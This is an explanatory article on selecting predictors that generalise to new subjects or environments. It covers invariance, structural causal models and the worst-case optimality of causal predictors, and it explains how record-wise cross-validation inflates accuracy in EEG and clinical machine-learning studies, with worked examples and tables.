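# Choosing predictors by their performance across environments in order to generalise to new subjects

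## What does it mean to judge a predictor across environments?

In statistics and machine learning, the data often come from one set of people, hospitals or periods, but the predictions are needed for another. One approach to this problem is to choose predictors by their performance across environments, which are the separate groups in the data. It prefers models that do well, and about equally well, in each group over models with the best score on the pooled records. Part of the justification comes from the theory of causation, where the relation between an outcome and its direct causes stays the same when other parts of the system change.

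A classifier for brain recordings might be trained on five volunteers, each wearing a cap of electrodes that pick up the brain's electrical activity through the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). On each trial, a screen tells the volunteer to imagine moving the left or right hand, and the algorithm learns to identify which hand from the recordings. It then has to classify a sixth person's recordings from the first trial on, with no earlier recordings from that person to learn from.

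Generalising to new subjects is difficult because people differ in anatomy, skull thickness, baseline rhythms and the mental strategies they use for the task, according to the survey *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026). These differences are large enough to identify individuals. In one experiment the survey cites, a standard neural network picked the right person out of 40 in up to 62.6% of cases, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Recordings from the same person also vary, and *Subject-Level Heterogeneity in EEG Motor Imagery Decoding* (2026) counts both kinds of variation as a major obstacle to decoding.

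### Risk, environments and shift

A predictor is a function $f$ that takes inputs $x$ (here, say, the strength of the signal in several frequency bands at each electrode) and returns a guess $f(x)$ at the outcome $y$. A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on each error, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, or the squared difference when the outcome is a quantity. An environment $e$ is a group of data gathered under one set of conditions, with its own joint distribution $P^e$ of inputs and outcomes. In the EEG example each subject is an environment; elsewhere it may be a hospital, a day or a country, and machine-learning papers often say "domain". The risk of $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there:

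$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P^e}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big].$$

Shift means that the new environment's distribution differs from those in the training data. Sometimes only the inputs change, as when the sixth person's signals are weaker overall but a given pattern still means the same thing. In other cases the relation between inputs and outcome changes, so that a pattern that meant "left" in the five volunteers means little in the sixth person. For tasks like imagined movement, Li and colleagues emphasise the second kind, because the same mental state produces different signals in different people. Domain generalisation is learning from several environments in order to predict in a new one, without any data from it.

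The default method takes no notice of environments. Pooled training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation (ERM), puts all $n$ records together and minimises the average loss:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{e}\sum_{i} \ell\big(f(x_i^e),y_i^e\big).$$

A subject with twice as many trials gets twice the weight.

A laboratory usually has many candidate models, with different frequency bands or classifiers, and must choose among them before the sixth person arrives. The standard tool is cross-validation, which divides the data into parts, trains the model on all but one, scores it on the part left out, and repeats this until every part has been left out once. The score depends on how the data are divided. Pooled validation sets aside random trials from all five people, so the model is scored on people whose other trials it was trained on. Leave-one-environment-out validation sets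 aside one whole person at a time, trains on the other four, and averages the five scores.

Both schemes rely on assumptions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) explain in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that pooled validation assumes new data follow much the same distribution as the training data. Leaving out whole environments relies on the weaker assumption that the old and new environments are drawn from one "meta-distribution" (a distribution over distributions), and it targets expected performance under that meta-distribution.

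### Average risk, worst-case risk and invariance

Doing well across environments can mean doing well on average. Suppose that environments come from a distribution $Q$, as if people walked into the laboratory at random from the population of future users. The aim is then

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{e\sim Q}\, R^e(f),$$

which was the first formulation of domain generalisation, according to Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*. The average error over all domains equals the error on one large mixture of them, as *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) notes. So pooled training is a perfectly sensible answer to this aim, provided that the data cover many people in roughly equal amounts. With five people the trouble is mostly that five is a small sample from $Q$.

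Averages hide their spread, though. Imagine a classifier that is right 90% of the time for nine people in ten and 50% of the time for the tenth, and another that is right 84% of the time for everybody. The first has the better average, 86%, and is no use at all to the tenth person. Someone who cares about that person may want to minimise the worst case instead:

$$\min_f \; \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f).$$

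Here $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ is the set of all environments the predictor might meet. The formula doesn't require probabilities for these environments, but it does require a decision about which ones to include. Eastwood and colleagues point out that the problem can't be solved with data from only some of the environments unless we restrict how the environments may differ. An unrestricted set would include a person whose signals mean the reverse of everyone else's. Distributional robustness, meaning low worst-case risk, is therefore always relative to a stated set. Minimising the maximum risk over the five training subjects alone protects against a change in the mix of those five, which is a much weaker guarantee than low risk on a new subject. Eastwood and colleagues also find worst-case predictors too cautious, because the worst case is often improbable. As a compromise, they propose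 minimising a high quantile of the risk across environments.

Invariance is a different sort of aim, because it concerns a relationship in the data and only indirectly a score. Pick some subset $S$ of the inputs and call them $X_S$. The relationship is invariant if

$$P(Y^e \mid X_S^e = x) \ \text{ is the same for every environment } e.$$

Once $X_S$ is known, the environment a record came from adds no information about the outcome. The assumption is that new environments arise through changes that do not alter this relationship between $X_S$ and the outcome. The changes can be large, and the environments need not be a random sample.

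An invariant predictor is not necessarily useful. If the screen shows "left" and "right" equally often to every volunteer, a classifier that uses no inputs passes the invariance test, because the chances are even for everyone, but it is right only half the time. Invariance also doesn't make error rates equal. The classifier will make more errors on a person who produces more ambiguous signals, even if each signal means exactly what it means in other people. Predicting well therefore requires choosing an accurate relationship from among the invariant ones.

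There may also be no invariant relationship to find. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2026) gives the example of predicting pneumonia diagnoses from chest X-rays. If hospitals differ only in patients and imaging protocols, a representation of the underlying disease can make the diagnosis independent of the hospital. If they also apply different diagnostic criteria, the same lungs get different labels at different hospitals, and in general no function of the image can remove that dependence. Slavutsky and Blei therefore return to average risk. Their model gives each hospital a random offset, estimates how widely the offsets vary, and averages over that variation when predicting for a new hospital.

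### Structural causal models

To say which relationships a change leaves alone, one needs a description of how the data arise. The usual one in this literature is the structural causal model, set out for instance by Weichwald and Peters (2020), in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*. Each variable $Z_k$ has an assignment

$$Z_k := f_k\big(\mathrm{PA}(Z_k),\,N_k\big),$$

where $\mathrm{PA}(Z_k)$ are its causal parents, the variables that directly determine it, and $N_k$ is random noise. The model also specifies the distribution of the noise. Drawing an arrow from every parent to its child gives the causal graph, which in the simple case has no loops. The sign $:=$ has a direction. *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables* (2013) compares it to assignment in a programming language: the right-hand side fixes the left, and one may not rearrange the equation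 as in ordinary algebra.

An intervention replaces one or more assignments and keeps the others. It may force a variable to a value, written $do(Z_k := a)$, or it may only alter the function or the noise. Weichwald and Peters use this small model to show why the distinction matters for prediction:

$$X_1 := N_1, \qquad Y := X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 := 10\,Y + N_2.$$

The noise terms are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the graph is $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$. Suppose $X_1$ is activity in some brain region, $Y$ is the person's reaction time in a task, and $X_2$ is the person's own rating, afterwards, of how slow the response was. Forcing $X_1$ to 5 moves the average of $Y$ to 5. Forcing $X_2$ to 5 does nothing to $Y$, because changing the rating afterwards doesn't change the reaction time. So $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $X_2$ is a proxy, an input that carries information about the outcome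 without causing it.

$X_2$ is a very good proxy. The best predictor from both inputs is $(X_1 + 10X_2)/101$, with a mean squared error of about 0.01, whereas the best predictor from $X_1$ alone has an error of 1. If a new person uses the rating scale differently, the factor 10 in the last assignment changes, which is an intervention on $X_2$. If we leave both predictors unchanged, their errors for the new person are as follows.

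| Factor in the new environment | Error using $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Error using $X_1$ alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (as in training) | 0.01 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.99 | 1 |
| −10 | 7.89 | 1 |

The distribution of $Y$ given $X_1$ is the same in every row, but the distribution of $Y$ given both inputs varies. The non-invariant predictor, which uses both inputs, still has the lower error when the factor has halved, and loses this advantage only when the factor drops below about 3. The choice between predictors depends on the aim and on the people one expects to meet. If factors stay between 5 and 10, using the proxy $X_2$ gives lower error both on average and in the worst case. If the factor can take any value, any nonzero weight on $X_2$ makes the worst-case error unbounded, so the best worst-case predictor uses $X_1$ alone.

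That last case is an instance of a general result for linear prediction with squared error. Bühlmann (2020), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, considers all environments, however extreme, that neither act directly on the outcome nor change the mechanism that links it to its causes. The causal coefficients have the lowest worst-case risk across these environments, so minimising the worst case over such a large set of possible changes leads to an invariant relationship. Minimising the average error does not always do so. If the factor varies around 10 from person to person, the predictor with the lowest average error still gives the proxy some weight.

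### From economics to brain recordings

The idea is older than machine learning. In the 1940s the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo asked why relations that fitted economic data well so often failed on new data. He answered in terms of "autonomy". A relation is more autonomous if it would still hold under a wider class of changes in the rest of the economy. He used a car as an example. Tests on a flat, dry road can establish a relation between the pressure on the throttle and the top speed that is accurate enough for driving. That relation fails as soon as any working part of the car changes, but the laws of thermodynamics that govern the engine still hold.

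Haavelmo also showed how to compute with the idea. In a 1943 paper, he imagined a government that decides to hold national income at a fixed level, and he worked out the consequences by changing the income equation while leaving the consumption and investment equations unchanged. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, considers this step the basis of all the formalisms of causal inference now in use. In 1960, Robert Strotz and Herman Wold recast the step as "wiping out" an equation altogether. Later work on graphs recast it as deleting the arrows that point into the manipulated variable, which is the $do$ operation above.

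All of this reasoning went from causes to invariance. According to Bühlmann, the reverse direction, from observed invariance to causes, received no attention until *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, preprint 2015, published 2016) introduced invariant causal prediction. This method searches for sets of inputs given which the outcome behaves the same way in all the observed environments. Bühlmann suspects the delay had to do with data, since invariance is much easier to detect in large and varied datasets.

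Weichwald and Peters brought the idea to cognitive neuroscience, where they thought it could help with two problems. First, experimenters can seldom intervene on a chosen part of a living human brain, because magnetic or electrical stimulation through the skull acts too broadly and ethical concerns limit the use of implanted electrodes. Second, it is unclear which variables a causal model of the brain should contain, such as single voxels of a scan or whole regions. A badly chosen aggregate can ruin a model, as total cholesterol does in medicine by adding together two lipoproteins with opposite effects on heart disease.

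Weichwald and Peters propose using the differences between subjects, sessions or recording days to partly make up for the missing experiments. A left-handed person just after dinner and a racing driver just before a race differ in many ways, but the relation between certain brain signals and reaction time may be the same in both. A candidate model should therefore predict well on each environment left out of training, and a statistical test should find no sign that the relation between its inputs and the outcome changes across environments. If a model fails, it has the wrong variables, an important variable was not measured, or the environments affect the outcome directly. Better variables can fix the first problem, but Weichwald and Peters know of no general remedy for the other two. A model that passes need not be causal, but they still consider it useful because it may predict in new environments.

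The argument depends on the claim that people differ, but not arbitrarily. Weichwald and Peters defend this claim by contrasting cognition with economics, where people can change their behaviour in response to a new policy and so undo the relationship it relied on. They argue that cognitive mechanisms also change, but not necessarily arbitrarily quickly. They think it fair to assume that some mechanism in one person on one day stays the same when, say, the visual input changes, and they expect moderate changes in other settings, such as when children develop or people learn a task. The claim seems reasonable for reaction times. It fits the classifier of imagined movements less well, because the instruction on the screen sets the outcome and the brain signals presumably follow from it, which would make the inputs effects of the outcome, like $X_2$ above. Weichwald and Peters treat the full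 causal structure of such recordings as unknown, and their own small EEG analysis tested only whether models that hold up across the training subjects also do better on new ones.

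## Why do tests on pooled data overstate accuracy on new subjects?

Records from one person usually resemble each other more than they resemble anyone else's. Pooled validation splits the records at random, so most test records come from people who also have records in the training data. A classifier can then score well by matching each test record to a person in the training data and repeating that person's label, which is called leakage of subject identity. This matching fails on new people, so the test score overstates accuracy on them.

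Medical papers call pooled validation "record-wise". They call validation on left-out people "subject-wise", whether it leaves out one person at a time or several.

### A diagnosis that no measurement predicts

Suppose a study has 100 records from each of 20 people, ten ill and ten healthy. Each record has ten measurements. On each measurement, people's averages have a standard deviation of 3, and each person's records vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 1. The diagnosis is unrelated to all ten measurements, so nobody could use them to diagnose a new person.

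A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the training record closest to the test record and copies its diagnosis. The expected squared distance between two records is $10\times(1+1)=20$ if they come from the same person and $10\times(9+9+1+1)=200$ if they come from different people. A random split into ten parts leaves about 90 of each person's records in the training data. The closest record therefore almost always comes from the same person and has the right diagnosis, so the classifier scores close to 100%.

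If we leave out one person at a time instead, the closest record belongs to somebody else, whose diagnosis matches only by chance. The expected score is 47%, because nine of the other 19 people share the diagnosis of the person left out. For new people, half of whom are ill, the expected score is 50%. The 2,000 records contain only 20 independent diagnoses, which the record-wise test does not show. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) describes a similar simulation, with 30 subjects, 20 EEG-like segments each and 64 features. Accuracy was 97.0% when segments from the same subject could appear in both the training and test sets, and 71.0% when one subject was left out at a time.

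The shortcut helps most here because each person has only one diagnosis. In the imagined-movement task, everyone imagines moving each hand, so knowing who produced a signal does not reveal the answer. A classifier can still gain from having seen what "left" looks like in that person, but the gain should be smaller.

### Measurements of the gap

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) compared the two splits on smartphone data from 30 people who were sitting, standing, lying down, walking or using stairs. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, classified the activity from 2.56 seconds of movement. Its record-wise error was about 2%, even when the data covered only two people. Its subject-wise error was 27% when it was trained on one person and tested on another, and about 7% when it was trained on 29 people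 and tested on the thirtieth.

To find out which of the two scores was right, Saeb and colleagues also simulated patients and healthy people, and tested each trained classifier on ten further simulated people. The subject-wise error was close to the error on these new people, but the record-wise error was far too low. The gap between the two estimates narrowed as the number of people rose from 4 to 32, because individuals became harder to tell apart.

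EEG studies of diseases have found larger gaps. Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, took two published neural network designs and changed only how the data were split. One network had to distinguish 49 people with Alzheimer's dementia from 49 who complained of memory problems but showed no measurable impairment. The other had to find the segments of a recording that contained an epileptic seizure. Aggul (2026), in *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, ran the same comparison with a random forest on children with and without attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and on adults with and without Parkinson's disease. Guessing gives 50% accuracy in all four tasks.

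| Task | People | Source | Random split | Whole people held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's dementia | 98 | Brookshire and colleagues | 99.8% | 53.0% |
| Epileptic seizures | 14 | Brookshire and colleagues | 79.1% | 65.1% |
| ADHD | 121 | Aggul | 95.6% | 61.0% |
| Parkinson's disease | 149 | Aggul | 92.0% | 56.2% |

The Alzheimer's result closely matches the worked example, but with real brain data. The gap for seizures is smaller, and Brookshire and colleagues give the expected reason, which is that the label changes within each person. Identity explains only part of Aggul's gap. Neighbouring two-second windows overlapped by half, so the random split also put pieces of the same signal in both the training and test sets.

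The effect also appears in voice recordings. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) uses the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to measure the detection of Parkinson's disease. The AUC is the chance that a random record from a patient gets a higher score than a random record from a healthy person. It was 0.892 with record-wise folds and 0.693 with subject-wise folds. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.087 to 0.330, which excludes zero but leaves the size of the difference uncertain.

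Record-wise testing has been common. Saeb and colleagues found it in 28 of the 62 studies of phones and wearable sensors they reviewed. The median reported error was 5.6% in those 28 studies and 13.0% in the subject-wise studies, but the studies addressed different problems, so the split may not explain the whole difference. Brookshire and colleagues found that only 17 of 63 deep-learning EEG studies clearly kept each person's data on one side of the split. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, a 2026 review of phone and wearable data on mental health around childbirth, lists two studies that divided the pooled days of all participants at random.

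Measurements taken close together in time also resemble each other. *Assessing and tuning brain decoders* (Varoquaux, Raamana and colleagues, 2016) studied programs that infer from brain scans what someone is seeing or doing, and compared their cross-validation scores with their accuracy on a large, separate half of the data. Because of this resemblance, leaving out single scans within one person gave very optimistic scores. Leaving out whole sessions removed most of the bias, but cross-validated accuracies were still typically uncertain by more than ten percentage points in either direction. The paper therefore recommends many random splits that each hold out 20% of the sessions or people, rather than leaving out one at a time.

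### The dispute over subject-wise validation

*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) presents the views of Max Little and Gaël Varoquaux, two reviewers of the 2017 paper, along with a reply from Saeb and colleagues. Little accepted that classifiers can rely on subjects' identities but denied that subject-wise validation solves the problem.

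Little instead assumes that each record comes from one of several clusters, one per person, and that the records are otherwise independent. A random split then gives training and test sets from the same distribution, as the theory of cross-validation requires. Leaving out a person violates that requirement because the training and test records come from different clusters. In voice recordings from people with Parkinson's disease, Little found that one feature had a different distribution in each left-out person than in the rest, while successive records from the same person were almost uncorrelated. On this view, low subject-wise scores may partly reflect underfitting, because the training data lack the left-out person's pattern.

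Saeb and colleagues replied that the right test depends on the intended use. A diagnostic tool will be used on patients who are missing from its training data, just as held-out subjects are. They wrote that with a record-wise test on a small group, one could "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses. Varoquaux agreed that a test for new patients must hold out all of a person's records. For forecasting how a known patient's illness will progress, the test should instead hold out that patient's later records.

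For diagnosis, Saeb and colleagues have the stronger argument. Little's cluster model describes further records from the same people, on which the nearest-neighbour classifier above would be almost perfect, but it doesn't describe records from a twenty-first person. The lack of correlation between successive records doesn't help either, because two records can be independent once we know whose they are and still share that person's average and diagnosis. Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, state that cross-validation is unbiased, whatever the measure of error, if a new record is related to the training data in the same way as a held-out record is. Random splits meet this condition for new records from known people, but generally not for records from new people.

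Some of Little's other objections remain valid. Splitting the data differently can reveal a shortcut but does not remove it from the classifier. If every ill person in a study is older than every healthy one, a classifier that detects age will pass both tests. Scores from leaving out one person at a time also vary widely when people differ and the study is small. Saeb and colleagues conceded that developers who have seen all the data may adjust their settings to suit it, which makes even a subject-wise score too high.

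### When leakage spoils the choice of model

An inflated score is a fault of estimation. Whether it also leads to the wrong choice of model is a separate question. Write $A(f)$ for the accuracy of model $f$ on new people and $B(f)$ for the amount that leakage adds to its record-wise score. If $B$ is the same for all candidates, every score is wrong and the best model still comes first. The order of two models $f$ and $g$ reverses only if $g$ is better on new people and leakage favours $f$ by more than the difference:

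$$B(f)-B(g) \;>\; A(g)-A(f) \;>\; 0.$$

If the worked example had an eleventh measurement for which a simple cut-off gave the right diagnosis for 70% of each person's records, a classifier using only that cut-off would score about 70% on either split. Nearest neighbour with all eleven measurements would still score close to 100% on a random split but little better than 50% on new people, because the ten useless measurements would dominate the distances. Record-wise validation would therefore select nearest neighbour, even though it is nearly 20 points less accurate on new people.

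The size of $B$ depends on how closely the model's predictions can follow the outcomes of individual people. Yuval and Rosset derive a formula for this, which extends a bias correction introduced in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* (2019). For outcomes coded 0 and 1, with $\hat y_i$ the prediction for record $i$ when that record is held out, the error on new people exceeds the expected record-wise error by

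$$\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat y_i,\,y_i \mid X)\big].$$

The covariance is taken with all the inputs $X$ fixed, so it measures only how much a held-out outcome varies with its own prediction. The two can vary together only through other training records that share something with record $i$, such as the person. The derivation assumes inputs drawn independently, but the result also holds in the original ten-measurement example, where the classifier answers "ill" half the time on both kinds of test. The prediction there nearly always equals the outcome, so the covariance is the variance of a fair coin, $1/4$, and the formula gives $2\times 1/4=0.5$, the whole gap between 100% and 50% accuracy. A rule that calls everybody healthy has zero covariance, so the formula gives no gap.

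Flexible models gain most from tests on pooled data because they can fit a separate answer around each person. Nearest neighbour does this by design, and a forest can do it with enough branches. A single cut-off on one measurement cannot, because it gives everyone on the same side the same answer. A linear rule lies in between. With many measurements, it can put quite a few individuals on the correct side even if the measurements have no general connection with the disease.

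Geethapriya and Pattabiraman (2026) measured unequal inflation most clearly, in *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG*. They used recordings from the same 121 children as Aggul, but with windows that did not overlap. They gave three models 95 features describing signal strength in different frequency bands, and gave three neural networks the raw signal.

| Model | Input | Random split | Whole children held out | Gap in points |
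|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (linear) | 95 features | 73.8% | 59.9% | 13.9 |
| Random forest | 95 features | 86.3% | 65.1% | 21.2 |
| Support vector machine (curved boundary) | 95 features | 90.0% | 65.6% | 24.4 |
| Recurrent network | Raw signal | 65.3% | 61.6% | 3.7 |
| Convolutional-recurrent network | Raw signal | 72.5% | 65.7% | 6.9 |
| Convolutional network | Raw signal | 75.2% | 72.7% | 2.5 |

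Among the three models with the same features, the two flexible ones gained more from leakage than the linear one, but their ranking stayed the same. The best model changed only in the comparison with the networks. The support vector machine was almost 15 points more accurate than the convolutional network on the random split, but 7 points less accurate on unseen children. However, both models had an AUC of 0.72 on unseen children, so they separated the two groups about equally well, and the network's lead in accuracy depended on its threshold for classifying a child as "ADHD" rather than "healthy".

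Geethapriya and Pattabiraman conclude that hand-made spectral features are highly vulnerable to leakage and that convolutional networks generalise. But Brookshire and colleagues' Alzheimer's network, which was also convolutional and trained on raw signals, lost 47 points of accuracy on new subjects, so a convolutional design is evidently not enough. Geethapriya and Pattabiraman's ADHD networks were small, and their settings were chosen by testing on held-out children, which may have kept them from fitting individuals.

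The size of the overstatement also depends on the kind of leak. *CoupleFlow* (2026) covers models that use EEG to work out which voice a listener is attending to. Models that compare the EEG with the sound and cannot memorise a particular story gained at most 2.0 points when training and test trials shared stories. Models that classify short windows of EEG gained 16.7 to 31.5 points when windows from the same trial appeared in both the training and test sets.

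Leakage can also hide differences between models by pushing scores close to 100%. Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025), in *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, trained more than 100,000 networks of four designs. With record-wise folds, three of the four designs scored close to 100% at detecting Parkinson's disease. With subject-wise folds, the median was 85.4% for the smallest of these three and 53.3% for the largest. Record-wise and subject-wise scores differed much less for imagined and executed hand movements, where the label varies within each person.

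Del Pup and colleagues also found a data leak that remains even when data are split by subject. Developers often stop training a network when its error on the held-out person is lowest, then report its score on that same person. When people were left out one at a time, this practice gave the larger network a median score of 100% for Parkinson's disease and made it look the best of the four. When data from one held-out person were used to decide when to stop training and data from another to measure the score, the smallest network ranked first.

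## Why should some relationships hold when the environment changes?

Testing a predictor on people whose data were all left out of training shows whether it generalises to new people, but does not explain why any predictor should. The invariance principle, which comes from structural causal models, offers an explanation. If environments may change anything except the mechanism that produces the outcome $Y$, then $Y$ is independent of the environment given the causal parents of $Y$.

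### From an unchanged mechanism to an invariant relationship

The argument has four steps.

1. In environment $e$, the outcome arises as $Y^e := f(\mathrm{PA}^e, N^e)$, where $\mathrm{PA}^e$ are the parents and $N^e$ is noise independent of them. No environment alters this mechanism, so $f$ and the distribution of the noise are the same everywhere.
2. Among the records whose parents have the value $x$, the outcome equals $f(x,N^e)$. Therefore $P(Y^e\le y \mid \mathrm{PA}^e=x)=P(f(x,N^e)\le y \mid \mathrm{PA}^e=x)$.
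3. Because the noise is independent of the parents, the condition on the right-hand side makes no difference, which leaves $P(f(x,N^e)\le y)$.
4. This probability depends only on $f$, on $x$ and on the distribution of the noise. None of them varies with $e$, so the distribution of $Y$ given its parents is the same in every environment.

Bühlmann calls the proof trivial, and all the difficulty is in the assumptions. Step 1 fails if an environment acts on the outcome directly. Step 3 fails if some unmeasured variable influences both the parents and the outcome. The argument allows the other variables to change in any way. Peters and colleagues allow environments to replace the assignment of every variable except $Y$ and to change the arrows among the inputs.

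The same argument can be made with a causal graph. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, add the environment to the graph as a variable $E$ that has no parents and points to whichever variables the environment alters. If no arrow runs from $E$ to $Y$, the environment can influence $Y$ only through $Y$'s parents, and holding the parents fixed removes that influence. The environment may also alter an effect of $Y$, such as a person's own rating of how slow their response was. This matters only if the rating is one of the inputs. In that case, knowing the environment again helps to predict $Y$, because the same rating indicates a slower response in someone who understates their slowness than in someone who exaggerates it.

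The inputs must include all the direct causes, because Peters and colleagues point out that the outcome's relation to an incomplete set of causes, or to indirect ones, may vary between environments. Suppose caffeine changes activity in a brain region, which changes reaction time. If people differ in how strongly caffeine affects the region, the relation between caffeine and reaction time differs between them, even if the relation between activity and reaction time is the same for everyone.

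In a linear model, the principle becomes a statement about regression coefficients. For every environment,

$$Y^e=\mu+\sum_{j\in \mathrm{PA}(Y)}\beta_j X_j^e+\varepsilon^e,$$

with the same intercept $\mu$, the same coefficients $\beta_j$ and the same error variance. Correlations may still differ. With one cause, a coefficient of 1 and an error variance of 1, the cause accounts for half the variance of $Y$ if its own variance is 1, and for 90% if its variance is 9. The mean squared error of the causal predictor, however, equals the error variance, so it is the same in every environment. In this linear setting, then, uniform performance follows from an unchanged mechanism.

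Peters and colleagues illustrate the pattern with measurements of gene activity in ordinary yeast cells and in strains that each lacked one gene. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, clearly varied more among the altered strains. Given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the distribution of YMR321C's activity no longer differed significantly between the two groups. One such pair proves little, since a test can miss a real difference. But when Peters and colleagues used invariance to search for causes among 6,170 genes, they found eight significant relationships. Bühlmann reports that six of these matched strong effects in the deletion experiments, so the search was reliable, although it found very few of the causes.

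### A worked example

Let $X_1$ again be activity in a brain region, $Y$ the reaction time and $X_2$ the person's own rating of how slow the response was, all in arbitrary units:

$$X_1 := N_1,\qquad Y := X_1+N_Y,\qquad X_2 := Y+N_2+m.$$

The noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The constant $m$ is the amount a person adds to every rating. It is 0 for everyone in the training data but may be different for a new person. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses an example with the same structure.

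In training, $X_1$ differs from $Y$ by $N_Y$, and $X_2$ differs from $Y$ by $N_2$. The two differences are independent and equally large on average, so the best predictor from both inputs is the plain average, $(X_1+X_2)/2$. For a new person, its error is

$$Y-\frac{X_1+X_2}{2}=\frac{N_Y-N_2-m}{2},$$

and the mean of its square is $\tfrac14+\tfrac14+\tfrac{m^2}{4}=0.5+\tfrac{m^2}{4}$. The causal model predicts $Y$ by $X_1$ alone. Its error is $N_Y$, with a mean square of 1 whatever the value of $m$.

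| Shift $m$ in the new person's ratings | Error using $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Error using $X_1$ alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (as in training) | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1.41 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1 |
| 4 | 4.50 | 1 |

The causal model predicts better only when $m$ is above $\sqrt2$ (about 1.41) or below $-\sqrt2$. That is a large shift, because the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.73 in training. A new person's average rating must therefore be off by about 0.8 standard deviations before ignoring the rating improves the prediction. If $m$ were normally distributed across new people with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the two-input model would be better for about 84% of them. Its average error across all new people would be 0.75.

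The shift is also easy to overlook in a test of invariance. If we fit a separate regression of $Y$ on both inputs for the new person, both coefficients and the error variance are still $\tfrac12$. Only the intercept changes, from 0 to $-m/2$. An analyst who gave each person a separate intercept would find nothing wrong with the two-input model, although its predictions for a new person could be far off.

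### When the causal predictor is the safest choice

Bühlmann's result on linear prediction implies that the causal model's advantage is in the worst case. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a version for any set of inputs $X_S$ that is invariant, meaning that the distribution of $Y$ given $X_S$ is the same in every environment. If the other inputs may behave in any way, no predictor has a lower worst-case squared error than the expected value of $Y$ given $X_S$. This is the causal predictor when $X_S$ consists of the causal parents of $Y$. Applying the result to the causal predictor therefore requires that the data include all the parents and that no environment changes the mechanism of $Y$.

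The proof compares the causal predictor with any rival that uses further inputs. In any environment, we can replace the further inputs with pure noise and leave the parents and the outcome as they were. The causal predictor does not use these inputs, so its error stays the same. The inputs now contain no useful information, so the rival's error cannot be lower than the causal predictor's. Because this holds whichever environment we start from, the rival's worst-case error is at least as large as the causal predictor's. In the worked example, replacing the ratings with random numbers of the same variance raises the error of the two-input model from 0.5 to 2, while the error of the causal model stays at 1.

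So the guarantee depends on allowing changes this extreme. If we know instead that $m$ always lies between $-M$ and $M$, the predictor with the lowest worst-case error is

$$(1-w)X_1+wX_2,\qquad w=\frac{1}{2+M^2},$$

and its worst-case error is $(1+M^2)/(2+M^2)$, which is below 1 for every finite $M$. For $M=2$, the rating gets a weight of $\tfrac16$ and the worst-case error is 0.83, compared with 1 for the causal model and 1.5 for the plain average. The causal model is the limit as $M$ grows without bound. Bellot and van der Schaar (2020), in *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization*, likewise note that causal predictors are optimal for arbitrarily large interventions on the inputs but typically not for moderate ones, and some training methods aim for predictors in between.

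*Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) considers environments that leave the mechanisms of the outcome and of some "stable" inputs alone, while the mechanisms of the remaining inputs vary arbitrarily. It finds that a predictor using only some of the stable inputs can have a lower worst-case error than one using all of them. The earlier proof relies on constructing, for each rival predictor, an environment where that rival does worse, and such an environment may no longer be among those allowed.

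Causal predictors can also have lower error on average if the proxy's relation to the outcome varies enough between environments. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyse a proxy $Z=\gamma Y+\eta$, where $\eta$ is noise and each environment draws its own factor $\gamma$ at random. If $\gamma$ has mean zero, high values of the proxy go with high outcomes in some environments and low outcomes in others, and the best weight on the proxy, averaged over new environments, is zero. Pooled training on a few environments nearly always gives the proxy a nonzero weight, because the sampled factors do not exactly cancel, and its expected error on new environments is never lower than that of the invariant predictor. If the mean of $\gamma$ is not zero, the proxy is useful on average, and the result holds only when $\gamma$ varies enough between environments. Most proxies that researchers would consider are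 presumably of this second kind, since they would have little reason to include a measurement with no consistent relation to the outcome.

### Invariant relationships that are not causal

The principle implies that the set of causal parents is invariant across environments, but an invariant set may not be the set of causal parents. Weichwald and Peters give a small system in which both the causal parents and a different set, $\{X_1,X_2,X_4\}$, are invariant.

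The worked example shows how this happens. For normal noise, the table lists whether the distribution of $Y$ given each set of inputs stays the same under three kinds of change.

| Inputs | Variance of $X_1$ changes | Shift $m$ in $X_2$ changes | $Y$ itself gains an offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Varies | Invariant | Varies |
| $X_1$ | Invariant | Invariant | Varies |
| $X_2$ | Varies | Varies | Varies |
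| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Invariant | Varies | Varies |

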